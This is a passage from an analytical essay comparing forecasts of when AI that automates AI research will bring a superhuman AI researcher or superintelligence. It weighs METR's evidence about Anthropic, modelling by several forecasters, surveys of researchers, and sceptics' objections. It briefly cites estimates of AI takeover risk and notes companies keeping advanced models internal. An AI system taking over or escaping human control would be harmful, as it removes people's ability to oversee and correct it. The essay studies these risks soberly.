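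The straight line already includes part of the loop. It runs at about 1.9 times the old pace, and most of the increase comes from AI, if METR is right. It reaches the superhuman AI researcher in July 2027, eight months after the update appeared. Without the added AI help, at 1.18 times the old pace, the same progress would take about 13 months and end in December 2027. So the help AI was already giving shortens the wait by about five months, and growth in that help removes some part of the five months between February and July. On these figures, the loop brings the superhuman AI researcher forward by between five and ten months, compared with a company that stopped using AI for research in November 2026.

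Kokotajlo and his coauthors on the update all now expect the milestone in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group puts the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, at 35% to 65% before 2028. Cotra gets a similarly early date from the same report, calculating that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

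These dates depend heavily on how quickly AI gets better at judging research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) presents a variant of the AI Futures Project's model with two kinds of research taste. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can check by running them. The second is knowing whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If both improve at the rate the project assumes, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves only a sixth as fast, it arrives in February 2029. Both versions include the loop, and the 20 months between them is longer than any plausible reading of the gap between July and February.

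### Why the saving depends on distance

The table compares these forecasts. For METR's model, the dates without AI help come from the rough calculation above, not from METR.

| Forecast | Milestone | With the loop | With no loop, or a weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors, 2020 | Transformative AI | – | 2050 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Artificial general intelligence | 2040 | – |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Superhuman coder | January 2027 | about 2 years later (weaker loop) |
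| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2031 | – |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | 9 months to 2 years later |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 | July or September 2027 (no further automation) |

The loop shortens forecasts by months to years, and much of that variation comes from how far away the milestone is. Suppose AI help starts now and adds half of today's pace of progress every year, so that progress is 1.5 times as fast after one year and twice as fast after two. The next table shows how long various milestones would take in this case, and if the help began three years later.

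| Wait at the old pace | Help starts now | Help starts in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 2.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | 4.6 years | 6.7 years |
| 20 years | 7.2 years | 9.5 years |

The loop saves about two months on the nearest milestone and almost 13 years on the furthest. If AI starts helping three years later, the loop saves no time on the nearest milestone, and the saving on the five-year milestone falls from about two years to six months. The estimated saving therefore depends heavily on whether a model includes partial automation.

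The loop's effect on a milestone also shrinks as the milestone approaches. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that a superhuman AI researcher was less than a year away, so the loop could take little time off that forecast, however strong it was. The same loop could take more time off the forecast for superintelligence, which is further away.

The large savings are also the least certain. For the milestone 20 years away, about two thirds of the saving comes after year 4, when progress is more than three times as fast as before. That is well above the 1.7 times that the AI Futures Project estimates from METR's data. The saving also assumes that AI help will keep outpacing the growing difficulty of research for several more years.

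## Why do informed forecasters still disagree?

Forecasters who accept much of the same evidence can still make very different forecasts. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who helped estimate *r* for computer chess. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%.

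Kokotajlo and Erdil both said this was not a huge difference, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil's two figures are consistent if the feedback loop of AI building better AI either takes off within a few years or runs into obstacles that take much longer to overcome.

### Will the speed-up compound?

Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra estimates that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and argues that better AI should speed them up further, which would bring better AI sooner. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation predicts superintelligence within a year.

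A simplified calculation shows how much timelines depend on whether the speedup compounds. Suppose superintelligence is five years away at the old pace of progress. If progress stays at twice that pace, it takes two and a half years. If progress starts at twice that pace and the pace doubles every six months, it takes about 13 months. If superintelligence is instead twenty years away at the old pace, it takes ten years without compounding and just under two with it. Whether the speedup compounds therefore matters most to forecasters who think a lot of progress remains, so their timelines can differ the most.

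Cotra says an extrapolation implies the one-year figure, which is a weaker claim than forecasting it. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads Cotra's word "naively" as an admission that the calculation oversimplifies. Before METR's report, Cotra's median estimate for "AI research parity" was early 2030. Parity is the point at which a company would be better off firing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020.

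Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke to Patel as a private individual in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He gives superintelligence perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows development, and puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, the METR researcher Nikola Jurkovic (2026) suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence, also assuming no slowdown.

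The AI Futures Project's forecasters all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a serious possibility.

Ryan Greenblatt, a careful forecaster, has changed his estimates quickly. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he judged that progress was only somewhat faster than in the past. The length of tasks that AI could complete was doubling every 135 days, compared with 210 days historically. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance.

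By March 2026 he had raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a bit below 30%. His main reason, given in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, was that several new models had performed better than he expected. His median for AI research parity was still early 2031. In November, Jurkovic reports, he pointed out that the speed-up METR had found doesn't appear in the *AI 2027* scenario until about March 2027.

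In January 2026, Cotra guessed that by the end of the year the best model would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 24 hours. Less than two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this guess much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. That measurement was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours.

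Good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier, so repeated revisions in one direction suggest that forecasters were reacting too slowly. Mowshowitz criticizes many of the November updates for this. The pattern is a fair reason to lean towards earlier dates than people gave in 2025, but it doesn't show that the latest revisions are still too small.

The November forecasts are also not fully independent. Most of them respond to the same METR report, so if METR's estimate is wrong, many of them are wrong too. Cotra thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Patel wrote parts of his essay on the subject with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal to cap computing for capabilities research.

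Davidson, who is more cautious about compounding, breaks the loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's report shows that the first step is much stronger than he had believed, but it changes his view of the second only slightly. Labour has already roughly doubled the pace without running into a chip shortage, which he says rules out the strictest views about computing bottlenecks, but a shortage could still set in later.

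He adds that people who doubt AI caused the acceleration still have to explain it. If research effort did not grow much faster, then the same effort must be producing more progress, and the third step is stronger than it looked. But Anthropic may also have sped up its purchases of chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suggests. Total effort would then have grown for a reason outside the loop, which could explain the acceleration without any of the three steps being stronger than before.

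### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Patel used to think superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

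Patel accepts Toby Ord's observation that AI systems show little sign of asking powerful new questions in mathematics, but he argues that this matters less in machine learning. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, even if no one can explain why.

Patel's most interesting example is the Transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, since others had already found its central idea, attention, to be useful. If so, an AI system that continually combined known ideas might have found it sooner. That partly answers the worry that AI will find hundreds of small improvements and miss the next big one. But such a system would also produce many bad combinations, and because the Transformer's advantage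 grows with scale, small tests might not have singled it out.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that AI's success in mathematics and programming is good evidence of how well it will do other work. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that companies train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check. Such training should produce large gains on checkable problems, but those gains don't imply similar gains elsewhere.

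He cites a study from the summer of 2026 that tested open-ended research directly, using research questions from papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published. AI agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions, and the human researchers then graded the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question. They also kept going when an approach had clearly failed.

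This is better evidence than most on either side, because the agents couldn't have read the answers and the graders knew the problems well. But it comes from testing particular models a few months ago, and the field changes quickly. A researcher named Yang describes a similar weakness in Der Spiegel (2026), saying that an open-ended search may stop after one loop if the AI system can't tell whether its output is good.

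Greenblatt's own tests, from early 2026, support both camps. On two very large software projects that were easy to check automatically, AI agents did what he estimates was the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful human work, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They spent most of their effort on small adjustments because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

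He had expected AI to manage tasks about 4 times as long when results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas, but the factor turned out to be about 20. He also thinks research taste is improving substantially more slowly than other skills, and that AI is several years from using expensive experiments as well as the best experts do. But as he understands it, much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, which very fast engineers with mediocre taste could speed up a lot.

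Patel's critics also ask who will define the measures that AI is supposed to optimize. Cindy Wu argues that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. He suggests others, like how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that methods tend to prove useful beyond the problem they were made for. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, and it now also generates images.

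The point about methods is strong, but the first measure, prediction error, is weaker than Patel suggests. OpenAI's prediction error barely fell for years while its models improved greatly. A company that automated the search for lower prediction error in those years would have missed most of the important improvements.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a more general objection in response to Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads about 26% of its research. He argues that delegating a task to AI doesn't automate it, automating tasks doesn't automate a whole process, and automating the process doesn't guarantee faster progress, let alone an intelligence explosion. His precedent is software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained.

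Narayanan expects research to go the same way. He thinks people will hand AI the tasks they understand well enough to specify and keep the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He predicts that automating every task in most intellectual jobs would not cause a sudden jump. He also warns that researchers who all use similar models may come to have similar ideas, which could slow their field's progress even as each of them produces more.

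His argument is a good reason not to treat the rising share of automated work as a measure of how much time is left, but a weaker reason to expect automation to have a small effect. Even if people still do a tenth of the work, research can go up to ten times as fast. If METR's estimate is right, automation at Anthropic has already sped up progress, at least on well-specified tasks. The software comparison can't rule that out, because an AI company can measure its models' scores more easily than a software company can measure what its users gain.

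*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises an older argument by François Chollet that basic constraints or diminishing returns would prevent an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns are real, but they stop the loop from accelerating only if *r* is below 1, and most recent estimates are too close to 1 to show whether it is.

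### How far can outsiders trust the companies' evidence?

METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic, which was hoping for a $1.4 trillion valuation, sold shares to the public. Salvaggio points to this timing, METR's close ties with the industry, and the redactions. Investors have reason to pay more for a company whose product is speeding up its own improvement.

Some people also distrust METR's other work. *Against the METR graph*, an article on the news site Transformer, argues that the organisation's measure of task length uses contrived programming problems and compares models with a very small, biased sample of people METR knows. METR has been open about the contrived problems, but the article argues that it has been less open about the sample.

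The incentives don't all favour a high estimate, though. A higher one brings Anthropic closer to the threshold in its safety policy, and METR's finding about the early-warning threshold is not good publicity. This makes deliberate exaggeration less likely, but it does little to rule out honest mistakes, which outsiders can't check for while the evidence is secret.

Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. That won't persuade someone who distrusts the companies, since repeating a claim doesn't add evidence for it. Greenblatt takes the possibility of a very fast takeoff seriously but still objects to the secrecy. In Redwood Research's April post on Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure, he calls the figure roughly the only direct public evidence of how much AI was speeding up the work. He thinks carefully surveying staff and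 managers is one of the best methods available, but complains that almost no information about the survey behind the figure was public.

Patel instead cites spending on coding agents at OpenAI. The heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 at the end of August. A company with scarce chips probably wouldn't allow this if the agents were useless. But spending is better evidence of how much OpenAI values the agents than of how much they speed up its models' improvement.

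Internal company data can also count against fast forecasts. Naam used such data from OpenAI and Google to compare the length of tasks that particular models could do at work with the length their benchmark scores implied. At an 80% success rate, the implied lengths were 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. The gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. In March, Greenblatt had thought that the task lengths models could handle were only 2 or 3 times shorter on AI companies' internal tasks than on benchmarks, and that this gap wasn't growing quickly.

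Part of the difference may come from using different success rates. Greenblatt mostly discusses tasks at which AI succeeds 50% of the time, but a few impossible requests affect a measure based on 80% success much more. OpenAI and Google could resolve this by publishing both the 50% and 80% figures, with a sample of the tasks their AI failed.

### What interviews and surveys have found

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having good ideas to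 be harder for AI.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The participants offered several explanations. Company researchers had watched confident objections fail year after year, and their employers encouraged them to discuss the subject. One participant said that anyone who raises it at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress tend to join these companies, and the companies gain from making large promises to investors.

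All of these could be true at once, so a forecaster can't settle the question by asking which group knows more. The study is also small, and its participants weren't a random sample. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. One author interpreted the interviews, and Claude sorted some of the answers.

The interviews are now most useful for the milestones that participants proposed before most of the evidence existed. The table compares some of these milestones with what happened later.

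| Milestone proposed in 2025 | Reached by December 2026? | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds ways to make pretraining significantly more efficient | At least on small models | An 11% cut in training time that Karpathy's agent found for a very small model in 2026 |
| AI completes 40-hour tasks half the time | Almost certainly on benchmarks, not in daily work | Scores that imply 26.7-hour tasks at 80% reliability; 46% success on real two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI |
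| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Partly | Months of work on large projects, but with bugs |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Disputed | Estimates from about 2.5 in the summer to about 12 in October |
| Companies use their most advanced models only internally | Partly | Unreleased models in use at Anthropic |
| AI gets better at judging research ideas in new fields | Partly | Claude improves on many poor choices but spoils good ones |
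| AI invents a new approach to the later stages of training, and shows that it works in a large model | Probably not | METR found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training alone |

The researcher who proposed the 40-hour milestone expected it to take perhaps five more doublings at four months each, which would have meant spring 2027. AI reached it early on benchmarks but has mostly not met the milestones that require judgement, so both camps can cite evidence for their views.

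In a pilot study, METR (2025) compared AI experts with superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. It asked both groups how likely effective compute was to start growing three times as fast, and how their answers would change if AI reached various milestones. One milestone was a panel of experts agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if that happened, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

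Those superforecasters expected capable AI to arrive later, and even assuming it had arrived, they doubted that progress would triple. The two groups also disagreed strongly about how likely four extreme events in society were. More evidence about what AI can do would therefore leave much of their disagreement unresolved. Measuring how fast progress goes as AI takes over the work would help more.

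### Where the predictions differ

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, and that people committed to one view have trouble even understanding the other. This is a good reason for each side to state in advance what it expects to happen.

Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo predicts superintelligence that year. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by then, Erdil's view gains support, but success at games and laundry would fit both views.

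In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked Narayanan how he would react to an agent that could reliably do the shopping or plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell. He replied that this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. But he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents that reliable.

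The next table lists results that would bear more directly on the loop.

| What to measure | If the speed-up compounds and carries over | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| How fast Anthropic's capability scores rise | Well above twice the old rate | About twice the old rate, or slower |
| Progress as Claude comes to lead most research tasks | Speeds up sharply | Changes little |
| Expert grades for AI on unpublished research questions | Rise quickly, as scores in mathematics did | Stay low while benchmark scores rise |
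| Length of the real tasks AI completes at OpenAI and Google | Catches up with benchmark estimates | Falls further behind them |

The grades are probably the most useful of these for outsiders, because independent researchers can repeat that test with every new public model and publish the results without a company's permission.

Deliberate slowdowns will make milestone dates harder to interpret. The forecasts from Christiano, Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project all assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but Anthropic has already begun to do so. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, forecasters will need to know how much of the delay was deliberate before they can tell who was right.
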